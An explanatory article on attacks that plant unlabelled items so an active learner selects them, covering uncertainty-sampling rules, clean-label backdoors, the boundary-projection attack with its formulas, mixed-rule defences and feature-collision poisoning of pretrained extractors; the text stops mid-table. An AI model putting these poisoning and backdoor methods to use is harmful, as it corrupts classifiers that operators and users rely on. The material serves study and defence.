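# Attacks that plant items for an active learner to select

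## How an active learner chooses what to label, and where an outsider can interfere

In active learning, the system training a machine-learning model chooses which examples should be labelled. A classifier can usually learn from raw items, such as photographs, emails or program files, only after someone has labelled a good number of them with the right answer. An active learner picks the items that look most useful from a large pool of unlabelled ones, sends them to an annotator (a person or another process that supplies labels) and retrains on the answers. The pool often draws on sources open to anyone, so an outsider can add items designed to look useful to the learner. Those items can then make up a far larger share of the labelled data than of the pool.

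Active learning exists because labeling data can take a lot of time. In *Active Learning Literature Survey*, the first large survey of the field, Settles (2010) reports that marking the individual speech sounds in a recording can take 400 times as long as the recording itself, or nearly seven hours for one minute of speech.

### The loop

An active learner starts with a small labelled set and a model trained on it. It runs the model over a pool of unlabelled items, scores each one with a fixed formula, and sends the highest-scoring items to the annotator. The formula is the selection rule, also called an acquisition function or a query strategy. The learner adds the new labels to the labelled set, retrains the model, and scores the pool again. The cycle ends when the labelling budget runs out or accuracy stops improving.

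In the pool form of the loop, the learner ranks the whole collection before it selects anything. In the stream form, items arrive one at a time and the learner decides immediately whether to ask for a label, often by checking the item's score against a threshold. A planted item, which an attacker has added and designed to be selected, must therefore outscore competing items in a pool. In a stream with a threshold, it only has to pass the threshold, however many other items also pass.

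Choosing which items to label helps because most labels improve a model only slightly. If a classifier already places an item deep inside one class, the label will probably match the model's prediction. The informative items lie near the boundary between classes. Settles illustrates this with 400 points in two clouds, one cloud per class. A classifier trained on 30 randomly chosen points got 70% of the remaining points right, and one trained on 30 points chosen for their uncertainty got 90%. That comparison uses a single random draw, probably an unlucky one, since the clouds barely overlap. The gap was smaller in a test on real text, averaged over ten splits of the data. After 30 labels, a model sorting baseball posts from hockey posts reached 81% with active selection and 73% without.

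In practice, the savings are less certain than such curves suggest. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025), a survey of people who work on language processing, found that doubt about how much active learning would save was one of three main obstacles to using it, as it had been in a similar survey more than 15 years earlier. Respondents nonetheless expected active learning to stay relevant.

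### Three ways to measure uncertainty

The commonest selection rules belong to a family known as uncertainty sampling: the learner selects the items on which the current model is least sure. A classifier gives each item a confidence for every class, and the confidences add up to 1. Write p₁ for the highest of them, p₂ for the second highest, and so on down to the last class. The standard formulas are:

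- **Least confidence:** select the item with the largest value of 1 − p₁.
- **Margin:** select the item with the smallest value of p₁ − p₂.
- **Entropy:** select the item with the largest value of H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where the sum runs over all the classes. H is zero when the model puts all its confidence on one class, and it peaks when every class gets an equal share.

Least confidence takes account of the top class only, margin of the top two, and entropy of all of them. Take three items and three classes, with natural logarithms for the entropy:

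| Item | Class confidences | 1 − p₁ | p₁ − p₂ | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.50 | **0.05** | 0.86 |
| C | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | **0.60** | 0.10 | **1.09** |

No rule picks A. Margin picks B because the model can barely separate its two leading classes, and the formula doesn't account for the model having nearly ruled out the remaining class. Entropy and least confidence pick C, where the model's confidence is spread widely. If the learner can afford only one label, an attacker who planted B succeeds against a margin rule but not against an entropy rule.

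Experiments also show that an attack built for one selection rule can be weaker against another. In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tuned planted images for high entropy and added them to a pool built from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. By the end of the run, learners using entropy had selected 89.4% of the planted images, learners using least confidence 95.8%, and learners using margin 35.5%. Random selection picked 8.6%, so the attack still did much better than chance against margin.

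With only two classes, the formulas agree. Because p₂ equals 1 − p₁, every formula depends on p₁ alone, and all of them select the item whose top confidence is closest to 0.5. Someone attacking a spam filter therefore doesn't need to guess which formula the learner uses. The same would be true of any two-way question scored this way, including a preference comparison, in which an annotator marks the better of two responses from a language model.

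None of these formulas depends on where an item came from or whether it resembles anything else in the pool. The 2009 version of Settles's *Active Learning Literature Survey* reported a suspicion that uncertainty sampling tends to pick outliers, which sit on the class boundary but are not representative of other items. One remedy multiplies an item's uncertainty by its average similarity to the rest of the pool. Researchers proposed it to avoid wasting labels, not to defend against attacks.

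### What a planted item has to do

A planted item has to meet two requirements. The learner must select it, and once it has a label it must do harm.

Selection can give planted items a larger share of the new labels than they have of the pool. Suppose planted items make up a fraction f of the pool, the learner labels a fraction b of the pool, and it selects a fraction r of the planted items (their selection rate). Planted items then make up f × r / b of the new labels. If the learner selects at random, r equals b on average, so the attacker's share of the labels is just f. In the experiment by Zhi and colleagues, f was 0.5% and b was 10%, so a selection rate of 89.4% gave the attacker about 4.5% of the new labels, roughly nine times the planted share of the pool. Because r cannot exceed 1, selection can multiply the attacker's share by at most 1/b. Active learning is meant to reduce labelling,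 but labelling a smaller fraction of the pool raises this limit and leaves more room for an attacker. The new labels join an older labelled set, which dilutes the attacker's share if it is large and clean.

Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, distinguish attacks that lower a classifier's overall accuracy from attacks that teach it one particular wrong response without changing its other behaviour. The first kind is easier to notice because the operator can see the accuracy fall.

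The requirements that an item be selected and that it do harm can also conflict. Zhi and colleagues point out that altering an image to make it harmful also changes the model's confidence in it, which may make the image less likely to reach the annotator. Their attack therefore has to search for images that still score high after the alteration.

In ordinary data poisoning, the attacker's items don't have to be selected. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples, and studies of it generally assume that the model trains on whatever the attacker inserts. Zhi and colleagues recreated this condition as a control by forcing every planted item into the first round of labelling, to estimate the most that their attack could achieve. Semi-supervised learning, in which a model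 trains on a few labelled items and many unlabelled ones, is closer to the ordinary case because the model trains on the unlabelled items without an annotator seeing them. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, manipulated such models with planted items amounting to 0.1% of the dataset. Carlini expected attackers to have easy access because people use unlabelled data for its low cost and so review it less carefully than labelled data. The same reasoning applies to an active learner's pool.

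An active learner that labels one item in ten will often pass over a carelessly made poison item. The selection step therefore gives some protection against careless attackers, but it helps those who have studied how it chooses items.

### Where the harmful label comes from

Some planted items end up with wrong labels, but not all do. A harmful label can arise in three ways, which require very different things of the attacker.

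*An honest annotator misjudges an ambiguous item.* Items that confuse a model sometimes confuse people too. Settles describes an early experiment by Lang and Baum in which the learner generated its own images of handwritten characters and asked people to name them. Many of the images were hybrids that contained no recognisable symbol. An attacker could plant such hybrids deliberately, but cannot be sure which label a puzzled annotator will choose, and an annotator with an "unsure" option may not choose a label at all.

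*An honest annotator correctly labels an item that carries a hidden pattern.* Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label certain pictures "bird". The attacker overlays a faint wave pattern on real photographs of birds and plants them, and the annotator labels them "bird". If enough of the birds in the training data carry the wave, the model learns to associate the wave itself with the label "bird", and may then classify a picture of a truck with the same wave as "bird" too. The pattern is the trigger, and the learned response to it, which appears only when the trigger is present, is a backdoor. Researchers measure the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class.

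In a clean-label attack, every planted item has the label an honest annotator would give it, so checking the labels cannot expose the attack. *Double-Cross Attacks* (Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher, 2021) used a clean-label backdoor against an active learner. According to NIST, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples than backdoors whose labels the attacker can set, but they make more realistic assumptions about what an outsider can control. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where attackers can submit program files to threat-intelligence platforms, but antivirus signatures or other outside methods supply the labels. The attacker must also be able to add the trigger to inputs after training, because the backdoor does not activate without it.

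The attacker might control the annotator by bribing a labeller, taking over an account or running the labelling service. The planted item then doesn't need to be ambiguous or contain a hidden pattern, because the attacker can enter the wrong label directly. The learner still has to select the item, since the annotator sees only what the learner sends. But this attacker controls a second part of the system, so their success is weak evidence of what someone could do by only adding items to the pool.

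### What the attacker knows

An attack that works when the attacker can see the whole model may fail when they can't, so every published result depends on an assumption about what the attacker knows. Miller and colleagues list what an attacker might know: the features the classifier uses, its type, its learning algorithm, that algorithm's settings, and the training set. A more common scale has only three levels. A white-box attacker sees the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. A grey-box attacker sees only the confidence scores the model returns, and a black-box attacker sees only the predicted labels.

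An attacker targeting uncertainty sampling gains a lot from having grey-box rather than black-box access. Least confidence, margin and entropy use only the model's confidence scores, so an attacker who can read those scores and knows which formula the learner applies can compute exactly how an item will rank against any other and keep altering it until it ranks high. An attacker who also has the parameters can calculate which change would raise the item's uncertainty score fastest instead of finding it by trial. An attacker who sees only labels has to infer uncertainty indirectly, for instance by checking how small a change to the item flips the prediction.

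Even exact scores become outdated as the learner retrains, so an attacker who tunes an item against the current model may face a different one at the next selection. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) applied the same three formulas to a different task, picking a clean subset out of poisoned training images, and found that scores taken at a single point in training gave erratic selections.

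Papers use the terms "black-box" and "grey-box" inconsistently. NIST counts an attacker who can query a model for its confidence scores as black-box, so the same attack can be grey-box in one paper and black-box in another. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences and found the terminology inconsistent. They also object that attackers often cannot observe a deployed model directly, and sometimes cannot reach it. Someone who posts spam on a social network may never learn whether a model scored the post, let alone what the score was.

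Yet attackers can produce items the learner finds uncertain without computing anything. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that passes the cases it finds uncertain to human analysts. According to NIST, 100 of 4,600 uncertain pages were adversarial, made with crude methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. The attackers were trying to evade the detector, and nothing suggests that they wanted an analyst's attention or hoped to influence later training.

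## The first attacks, 2012 to 2017, and the dispute over mislabelling

The earliest attacks came out of work on intrusion detection and spam filtering, where the people producing the data already adapt to the classifiers. In *Sampling Attack against Active Learning in Adversarial Environment*, Zhao, Long and colleagues (2012) modelled the contest between attacker and learner as a game and proposed two attacks on how the learner chooses items. As their names indicate, the adding attack puts items into the material the learner samples from, and the deleting attack takes items out. Both attacks lowered the sampling efficiency of an active learner built on naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each feature of an item, such as each word in an email, as separate evidence for a class and multiplies the evidence together.

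Sampling efficiency is roughly how much the learner gains from each label it requests. A learner that loses efficiency may still reach the same accuracy, but only with more labels. Practitioners already doubt how much labelling active learning saves, so an operator could easily blame the loss on the method and never suspect an attack. Slowing a filter's learning may be enough for a spammer, because new spam gets through until the filter catches up.

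An outsider can rarely delete other people's items from a pool, but a spammer can produce much the same pool by withholding their own messages that the filter would have learned from. Withholding also leaves the operator with nothing suspicious to inspect.

### Why security systems need active learning

Brad Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2014) argued in *Adversarial Active Learning* that security needs active learning more than other fields do. Photographs of birds change little from year to year, so a bird classifier can keep using its old labels. The makers of spam and malicious programs keep changing them to get past the classifier, so the operator constantly needs labels for new material. Those labels are expensive because, as Beaugnon, Chifflier and Bach (2018) point out in *End-to-End Active Learning for Computer Security Experts*, labelling security data takes expert knowledge.

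*Scalable Platform for Malicious Content Detection Integrating Machine Learning and Manual Review*, a thesis from the University of California, Berkeley, describes a malware detector that is retrained periodically. In each period, the detector uses the current model's output and outside information about newly emerged program files to choose which files a person should label. On a collection of more than a million files gathered over two and a half years, sending a small fraction to human reviewers appreciably improved detection.

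Attackers can supply some of the new material that an active learner needs labelled, so the need for fresh labels gives them an opening. Brad Miller and colleagues separated the weaknesses that active learning introduces from existing weaknesses that it makes worse. Planting items to suit a selection rule exploits a new weakness, because the attack requires a system that has such a rule. Wrong labels are an old problem that active learning can make worse by training on fewer labels. One wrong label is 5% of the training data when there are 20 labels, but only 0.005% when there are 20,000. Their paper mostly described open problems, and it proposed a software testbed called SALT (Security-oriented Active Learning Testbed) for studying active learning under attack.

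An adversary can attack an active learner through the pool, the model's responses or the annotator. In the example that started the dispute, the attacker adds items to the pool and knows the model exactly. The example's assumptions about the annotator are less clear.

### Points planted near a line

The example in the 2014 paper uses a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a straight line (or its flat equivalent when there are more than two features). Training finds the line with the widest gap on either side, and the line's position depends only on the labelled points nearest to it. Uncertainty sampling is simple with this classifier because the learner just selects the unlabelled point closest to the current line for labelling.

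The data consist of two round clouds of points on a plane, one for each class, centred at (2, 0) and (−2, 0). Within each cloud, both coordinates have a standard deviation of 1, and the two classes are equally common. The best possible boundary is the vertical axis, which still puts about 2.3% of points on the wrong side because the clouds overlap slightly.

At every round, the attacker adds one point close to the learner's current dividing line, at the place where a label would reduce the classifier's accuracy most. The learner selects the new point, and its label moves the line and makes the classifier worse. The attacker then plants the next point beside the new line.

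To pick the most damaging place to plant an item, the attacker has to work out how accurate the classifier would be after each possible addition. Critics first objected to the amount of knowledge this takes, which is considerable.

### The objections

David Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning*, reviewed the 2014 example along with several other well-known attacks on machine learning, then ran their own version of it. They thought its assumptions were far too favourable to the attacker. (David Miller, of Pennsylvania State University, is not part of Brad Miller's group. He later co-wrote the 2019 survey of attacks and defences used in the previous section.)

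The attacker is assumed to know the true distribution of the data, meaning how likely every combination of features and class is. Nobody in machine learning knows this, so people train models to estimate it from a limited sample. Someone who knew the distribution could write down the best possible classifier without training. David Miller and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic even for an insider.

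The attacker also knows exactly where the boundary lies after every round of labelling. An outsider could learn this only by probing the system heavily between labels. This is feasible in two dimensions, where two points fix a straight boundary. An attacker who sees only predicted labels can find each point by starting with one item from each class and repeatedly halving the gap between them, testing the midpoint each time. Ten tests narrow the gap about a thousandfold, so some 20 probes recover the line. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features, so a flat boundary takes 784 points to fix, and the same method needs nearly 8,000 probes after every label. An attacker who can read confidence scores would need only about one probe per feature, but documents and larger images can have tens or hundreds of thousands of features.

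The learner in the example also has no defences, because it always takes the point nearest the line without checking whether that point looks odd. For the attack to work well, many planted points must lie near the boundary, where genuine ones are scarce. Once the line has settled on the vertical axis, only about 1% of genuine points lie within a tenth of a unit of it, or about two in a pool of 190, so fifteen planted points in that strip would be conspicuous. David Miller and colleagues expected a simple anomaly detector to stop the attack, but left testing such defences to future work.

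Their remaining objection concerns the annotator. They read the 2014 example as allowing the annotator to give planted points wrong labels, and considered this crucial to its success, while admitting that the description is not very clear. What "wrong" means here needs some care, because near the boundary either label is possible. For the two clouds, the chance that a point with horizontal coordinate x belongs to the right-hand class is

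P(right-hand class) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4x)).

At x = 0.25, the probability of the right-hand class is 73%. An annotator who follows the best fixed rule will always answer "right-hand class" there, while one whose answers follow the true odds will say so 73% of the time. David Miller and colleagues accept both standards but object that the 2014 example requires neither. An annotator bound by neither could always give the most damaging label. Answers that follow the odds also include mistakes, but these fall on both sides of the boundary and tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, whereas consistently damaging answers do not.

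If the critics were right, the 2014 attack works only when the annotator is corrupt or badly confused in a way that helps the attacker. An outsider who can only add items to the pool has no control over the annotator. The critics therefore set out to test whether planted items could do harm when the annotator applies one good rule throughout.

### The boundary-projection attack

Their attacker has the same information as the learner: the labelled set, the pool and the current boundary. The attacker does not know the true distribution and plants one item before each selection, in two steps.

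The attacker starts with all the items in the labelled set and the pool and moves each one straight onto the current boundary by the shortest route. This is a projection. If the boundary consists of the points where w·x + b = 0, where w lists the weights the classifier gives to the features and b is a constant, then an item x lands at

x′ = x − ((w·x + b) / ‖w‖²) w.

Suppose the learner's current line is tilted, with w = (1, 0.5) and b = 0. A genuine point at (3, −1) from the right-hand cloud is then moved to (1, −2). This new point is exactly on the learner's line, so the learner can't be more uncertain about any other item in the pool. But the annotator can label it easily, because it is a full unit to the right of the true boundary. The fixed-rule annotator labels it "right-hand class", and even an annotator who followed the odds would do so 98% of the time.

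Projecting everything produces as many candidates as there are items, all of them certain to attract uncertainty sampling. The attacker then chooses the one from which the learner should gain least. To measure gain, David Miller and colleagues used an existing selection rule, maximum expected utility, which a learner would normally use to find the *most* helpful item. The score of a candidate x is

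U(x) = Σ p(y | x) · (1/N) · [ S(y) + A(y) ],

where the sum runs over the two labels y that x might receive. For each label, the attacker imagines that the annotator has given it and retrains the classifier accordingly. S(y) adds up the confidence that the retrained classifier places in the known labels of the labelled items, including the candidate. A(y) adds up, over the remaining unlabelled items, how far the retrained classifier agrees with the current one. N is the total number of labelled and unlabelled items, and p(y | x) is the current classifier's own estimate that x has the label y. A support vector machine gives only a side of the line and a distance from it, so the researchers held back a few labelled items with which to convert distances into probabilities.

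If the current classifier gives an unlabelled item confidences of 0.9 and 0.1 for the two classes, and retraining changes them to 0.8 and 0.2, the item contributes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 to the agreement term. It contributes 0.5 if the retrained classifier is evenly split, and only 0.18 if retraining reverses the confidences to 0.1 and 0.9. The total is therefore low when training on a candidate and its label would make the classifier uncertain about much of the pool or reverse its predictions there. The attacker plants the candidate with the lowest total.

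The attack doesn't need the true distribution, because the formula uses only the learner's own model and data. The attacker doesn't have to predict the annotator's answer either, because the formula averages over both labels, which get about equal weight for an item on the boundary. With 200 items to project and two labels to try for each, planting one item takes 400 rounds of retraining. That is easy with a small linear classifier but would be a serious computational burden with a large neural network.

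The critics kept one of the assumptions they had objected to, that the attacker knows the exact boundary after every label. Their experiments therefore bear on the argument about the annotator but not on the argument about probing.

### Two clouds again

The first experiment used the same two clouds. The researchers drew 105 points from each class, put five from each into the starting labelled set and held back another five from each for the probability estimates. The remaining 190 points formed the pool. They measured accuracy on another 200 points from each class. The annotator labelled each point according to its side of the vertical axis, and the researchers retrained the classifier after every label.

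In a single trial run, the attacked learner's line was visibly tilted away from the vertical after nine labels, even though the annotator had labelled every item correctly by the fixed rule. This suggests that the attack can do at least short-term harm without mislabelling.

Correct labels can have this effect because a line is rigid. Labelling a point on the current line moves the line in the right direction at that point, but may move it in the wrong direction elsewhere, where the learner has no labels to hold it in place. With only ten starting labels, much of the plane is unprotected in this way. By choosing where the learner spends its labels, the attacker also decides which parts of the plane remain unlabelled.

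Under pure uncertainty sampling, the attacked learner did worse for about the first 15 labels, then recovered and found a good boundary. These results are averages over ten trials, each with a new random choice of starting labels from the same 210 points.

The learner recovered and converged even though the attack had completely taken over the labelling. Each planted point lay exactly on the line, so the learner chose it every time. After 15 rounds, planted points made up only 7% of everything that had been in the pool but had received all 15 new labels. David Miller and colleagues suggest that once the line is close to the best one, further points planted on it may even help to refine it. This fits the purpose of uncertainty sampling, which is to obtain correct labels close to the boundary.

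In this case, the attack caused only a delay. Zhao and colleagues had reported a similar loss of efficiency with a different classifier. David Miller's group thought the damage would probably last if an annotator mislabelled the planted points, but they did not test this.

### Fives and sixes

The second experiment trained the classifier to tell fives from sixes in MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The sizes were the same as before: 105 images of each digit, with five of each in the starting labelled set, five of each held back and the remaining 190 in the pool. The test set held 456 fives and 462 sixes. The researchers again averaged the results over ten trials.

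The delay was much longer for the digit classifier. Uncertainty sampling went from the best of the compared rules without an attack to the worst under attack. The delay was probably longer because this classifier's boundary can be wrong in many more ways. An angle and a position fix a line on a plane, and a few correct labels near the line soon determine both. The digit classifier has a weight for each of 784 pixels, so 15 labels constrain it very little, and the attacker can keep finding directions in which the boundary is still poorly determined.

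Some of the planted digits, once moved onto the boundary, look like a five and a six printed on top of each other. For the two clouds, the researchers could justify their annotator's labels by pointing to the true boundary, but a superimposed five and six has no true label. For the digits, their annotator was a second support vector machine trained on the entire data set. A flat boundary separates the fives and sixes in that set perfectly, so this annotator labelled every genuine image correctly. It also gave every hybrid a definite label. It labelled four examples printed in the paper as six, six, five and six.

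David Miller and colleagues call this labelling objective because the annotator applies the same rule to everything. The rule is consistent, but a person looking at the same image might well decline to answer. One of their own criticisms of earlier attacks is that human annotators can defeat them by rejecting samples they can't confidently classify. The same criticism applies to their digits. Lang and Baum's annotators had faced similar hybrids in the early experiment that Settles describes. The digit experiment therefore shows that a learner can lose a lot of time on labels that follow a consistent rule, but it is weaker evidence about human annotators, who can answer "neither".

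### How much the annotator matters

The two groups were partly arguing about different kinds of harm. The 2017 results do not show lasting damage in two dimensions with a good annotator, and the critics did not deny that a bad annotator makes the attack stronger. In a footnote to their 2019 survey, the critics Miller, Xiang and Kesidis accepted that the assumption in the 2014 example is reasonable when the annotator is unreliable or an insider.

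Both conditions occur in practice. Beaugnon and colleagues complain that researchers studying active learning for security often treat annotators as oracles that supply correct labels, and mostly ignore what the work is like for them. An analyst who sees a long run of strange borderline files may well mislabel some. But it isn't clear that fatigue would help an attacker who relies on wrong labels, because tired analysts make errors in both directions and the attacker wants errors that all push the boundary the same way.

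Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021) later studied the case in which an adversary chooses the errors. Items arrive in a stream, and the adversary decides whether to corrupt each item's label before the learner sees the item. With a slightly more cautious threshold for ruling out candidate classifiers, a standard algorithm still worked under mild forms of corruption, using nearly as few labels as it would without corruption. It could fail under corruption in general, so they designed a new algorithm that is provably correct in that case.

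Correct labels alone were never much protection. In a 2011 example that David Miller and colleagues recount in their review, Huang, Joseph and colleagues showed that an attacker could ruin a naive Bayes spam filter by sending spam that contained many words common in ordinary email. The training process correctly labelled these messages as spam, so the filter learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. Once the messages made up as little as 5% of the training data, the filter began rejecting legitimate mail in large numbers. The 2025 attack by Zhi and colleagues also works with correct labels, but it has to get past a selection rule, which the spam attack did not.

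An honest annotator therefore limits the damage an outsider can do by controlling only the pool, but does not prevent it. Honest labelling limited the damage tightly for the two clouds and much less for the digits, and most real classifiers have more features than either.

### Mixing the selection rules

Both attacks rely on the learner always choosing the item nearest the boundary. David Miller and colleagues proposed making the choice less predictable. At each round, the learner uses uncertainty sampling with probability 1 − p, and otherwise uses either maximum expected utility or a random draw from the pool. *Defending active learning against adversarial inputs in automated document classification* (Pi, Lu and colleagues, 2016) had already addressed the protection of active learners a year earlier.

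The defence works by rationing. The learner picks a planted item at every uncertainty round, so the attacker's share of the new labels is

(1 − p) + p·s,

where s is the chance that the other rule picks a planted item too. Under random selection s is simply the planted share of the pool, a few per cent in these experiments. Under expected utility it should be close to zero, since the attacker deliberately plants the items that score worst by that measure. Raising p from 0 to 0.75 therefore cuts the attacker's share from all the new labels to about a quarter. That is still several times the planted share of the pool. But the other three quarters of the budget now go mostly to genuine items, which hold the boundary in place.

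The results for mixtures with expected utility, alongside each rule used on its own, were as follows:

| Selection rule | Two clouds, under attack | Digits, under attack | Without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only (p = 0) | Worse for about 15 labels, then recovers | Worst of the rules, with a long delay | Best of the rules on digits |
| Mixed (p from 0.25 to 0.75) | Better as p rises | Better as p rises; fast, steady improvement at 0.75 | Little difference between values of p |
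| Expected utility only (p = 1) | Barely affected; fastest early gains, inferior final boundary | Fastest early gains, inferior final boundary | Inferior final boundary in both experiments |
| Random only | Withstands the attack, but ends less accurate than the mixtures | Does well | Does poorly on digits |

Expected utility is the exact opposite of the attacker's criterion, and the attack hardly affects it. Used alone, however, it produced an inferior boundary with or without an attack. In the cloud experiment, the researchers noticed that it kept choosing items from the same class, which left the learner with an unbalanced training set. The scoring formula may contribute to this, because it rewards agreement with the classifier's current predictions, and many of those are wrong when the classifier has been trained on only ten labels. Adding some uncertainty sampling reduced the imbalance.

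David Miller and colleagues found that, without an attack, mixing did not significantly reduce final accuracy or increase the number of labels needed. The value of p made little difference within the range they tested. On digits, though, pure uncertainty sampling still performed best when there was no attack, so mixing had some disadvantage. Choosing an item by expected utility also takes more computing time than a random draw, because the learner must retrain twice for every item in the pool, whether or not an attacker is present.

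Another of their reasons for keeping some uncertainty sampling was that it is good at finding classes nobody has labelled yet. For a security system this may matter more than a slightly better boundary, since the unlabelled class could be a new kind of intrusion. Neither experiment tested this benefit, because each had two classes and the learner started with examples of both.

The attacker in these tests did not adapt to the defence, and kept planting one item per round, the one with the lowest expected utility, as if the learner still relied on uncertainty alone. An attacker who knew about the mixture could plant many more items, so that random draws picked them up more often, or look for harmful items that still score well on expected utility. In their survey, Miller, Xiang and Kesidis note that attackers who know about a defence have often beaten it by targeting it. They also describe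 a broader version of the mixture, in which the learner may sometimes choose the most outlying item in the pool, or the one most likely to belong to a category of special interest. Each added rule makes the next choice harder to predict, but it also gives an attacker another rule to exploit, and outlying items are very easy to make.

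## Feature collisions: planting items against a shared pretrained model

The 2014 attack on linear classifiers assumed that the attacker knew the learner's boundary after every label. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning* (Müller and Böttinger, 2021) describes an attack that doesn't need this knowledge. Many people build classifiers on top of a pretrained network that anyone can download. An attacker who downloads the same network can prepare planted items without querying the victim's system.

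### Transfer learning

Training a large image classifier from scratch takes a lot of data and computing power. *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) reports that training Google's InceptionV3 network took two weeks on eight graphics processors and used about 1.28 million labelled images. Most organisations lack the resources to do this for every new task, so they use transfer learning, which means adapting a network that someone else has trained.

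A neural network processes an image in layers, each working on the output of the one before. All the layers but the last turn the pixels into features, a list of numbers that describe the image. The last layer turns the features into a confidence for each class. In the simplest form of transfer learning, the user removes the last layer and keeps the rest as a frozen feature extractor, meaning that its parameters no longer change. The user trains only a small new classifier, called the head, on the features.

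Adapting a pretrained model can work with very few labels. Wang and colleagues adapted a face-recognition network to 65 new people using ten photographs of each, and it was 93.5% accurate. The same architecture without the pretrained parameters did little better than guessing.

People who are short of labels also have good reason to use active learning, and the two methods combine easily. Müller and Böttinger cite earlier work by Kale and Liu in which the combination cut the labels needed by up to half. Researchers still use this design with newer extractors. *Revisiting Active Learning in the Era of Vision Foundation Models* (2024) and *Conformal Cross-Modal Active Learning* (2026) both train linear heads on features from DINOv2, a public image network. The 2026 system computes the features once and reuses them in every round.

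### What the attacker knows

The attacker can add a small number of unlabelled items to the pool but cannot change any label, and the annotator is honest. The attacker knows which feature extractor the learner uses and has white-box access to it. They don't know the selection rule, and they have less than black-box access to the head because they cannot even see its predicted labels.

Knowing the extractor is enough because the head receives only features. If two images have identical features, the head gives them identical confidences, whatever it has learned. Wang and colleagues used this to fool finished classifiers by altering one image until its features closely matched those of an image from another class. The classifiers then tended to confuse the two. *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* (2019) also attacked finished classifiers using only the pretrained model, without knowing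 which classes they distinguished.

The attacker has to identify the right extractor. This is often easy, because most transfer learning starts from a few standard public models, as *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes. An attacker who isn't sure can send specially made pairs of images to a closed classifier and infer from the predicted labels which public model it uses, as *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (2021) describes. But this requires query access, which Müller and Böttinger's attacker otherwise doesn't need. A wrong guess could ruin the attack, since images with nearly the same features under one extractor may have quite different features under another. To reduce this risk, *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) suggests tuning the planted images against several extractors at once.

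### Moving many images to one point

The attacker starts with ordinary images from all the classes and picks one feature vector, μ, as a common destination. For each image x, the attacker then searches for a small change δ that solves

δ = arg min ( ‖f(x + δ) − μ‖ + β‖δ‖ ),

where f is the feature extractor and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The first term measures how far the altered image's features are from μ, and the second measures how much the image has changed. The constant β sets the balance between them, and a larger β keeps the image closer to the original.

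The attacker can solve this by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes the small change to the pixels that lowers the total fastest. Müller and Böttinger used up to 500 steps for an image and 2,000 for a sound recording. Each item took one to two minutes on an ordinary processor without a graphics card, so 500 items would take between 10 and 16 hours.

The attacker ends up with pictures of birds, horses and dogs that look almost unaltered but have nearly the same features, which is called a feature collision. The match is close but not exact. For one of the image collections, the search reduced the total from about 66,000 to 108.

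The idea comes from Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), who used it more narrowly in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. They altered one correctly labelled training image so that its features matched those of a particular test image from another class. Training the head on the altered image made the head misclassify that test image. With a frozen extractor and a classifier for dogs and fish, this worked for all 1,099 test images they tried, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.2% on average. The altered image was always part of the training data, so it didn't have to be selected. In Müller and Böttinger's attack, the planted images collide with one another, and the collision also gets them selected.

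### Why the learner keeps selecting them

Labeling an item normally makes a model more certain about similar items. In the boundary-projection attack of 2017, each new label moved the boundary, so the attacker had to plant another item next to the new boundary. But the model stays uncertain about colliding items no matter how many of them the annotator labels.

Suppose the learner has labelled n planted items, of which nₖ belong to class k. Because they share the same features, the head must give all of them the same confidences, q₁, q₂ and so on. Training a classifier usually means minimising the average of −log(confidence in the correct label), which for these items is

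−Σ (nₖ / n) log qₖ.

This is smallest when each qₖ equals nₖ / n, so the head does best by matching the mix of labels it was trained on. If ten classes are equally common among the planted items, every confidence should settle near 0.1. All three standard uncertainty formulas then give their most extreme score (for entropy, log 10, or about 2.30). The attacker therefore doesn't need to know which formula the learner uses, although Müller and Böttinger tested only entropy.

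More labels cannot resolve the uncertainty, because the features contain nothing that separates the birds from the horses. Retraining doesn't help either, because a frozen extractor gives the planted items the same features each time.

The even mix of classes is important because if all the planted images showed birds, the head would soon associate their shared features with "bird", and the learner would stop selecting them. With only two classes, the entropy of the planted items would tend towards log 2, or 0.69, which many genuine items could exceed. The attacker therefore needs a rough idea of the learner's classes, which the stated threat model doesn't include.

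Müller and Böttinger chose the zero vector as the destination μ and found that this made the search converge more easily. Genuine items almost never have such features, so the learner should be uncertain about the planted ones even before it has labelled any. More exactly, a one-layer head computes its class scores as Wz + b, where z is the feature vector, W holds the weights and b is a constant for each class. When z is zero, the scores equal b and contain no information about the image. Other destinations, such as the average of the genuine features, worked less well. The attacker can also save effort by starting with images whose features are already close to μ.

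### The experiments

Müller and Böttinger tested the attack on two collections of photographs with ten classes each, STL-10 and CIFAR-10, and on recordings of ten spoken commands such as "left" and "yes". They used ResNet-50, which produces 2,048 features, as the extractor for the images and YAMNet for the sound. The head had one or two layers. For each data set, they added 500 planted items to the pool. The learner started with 20 clean labels and then requested 500 more, always choosing the item with the highest entropy.

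| Data | Layers in head | Selection rate | Rate expected at random | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 1 | 100% | 12.6% | 86.2% | 34.7% |
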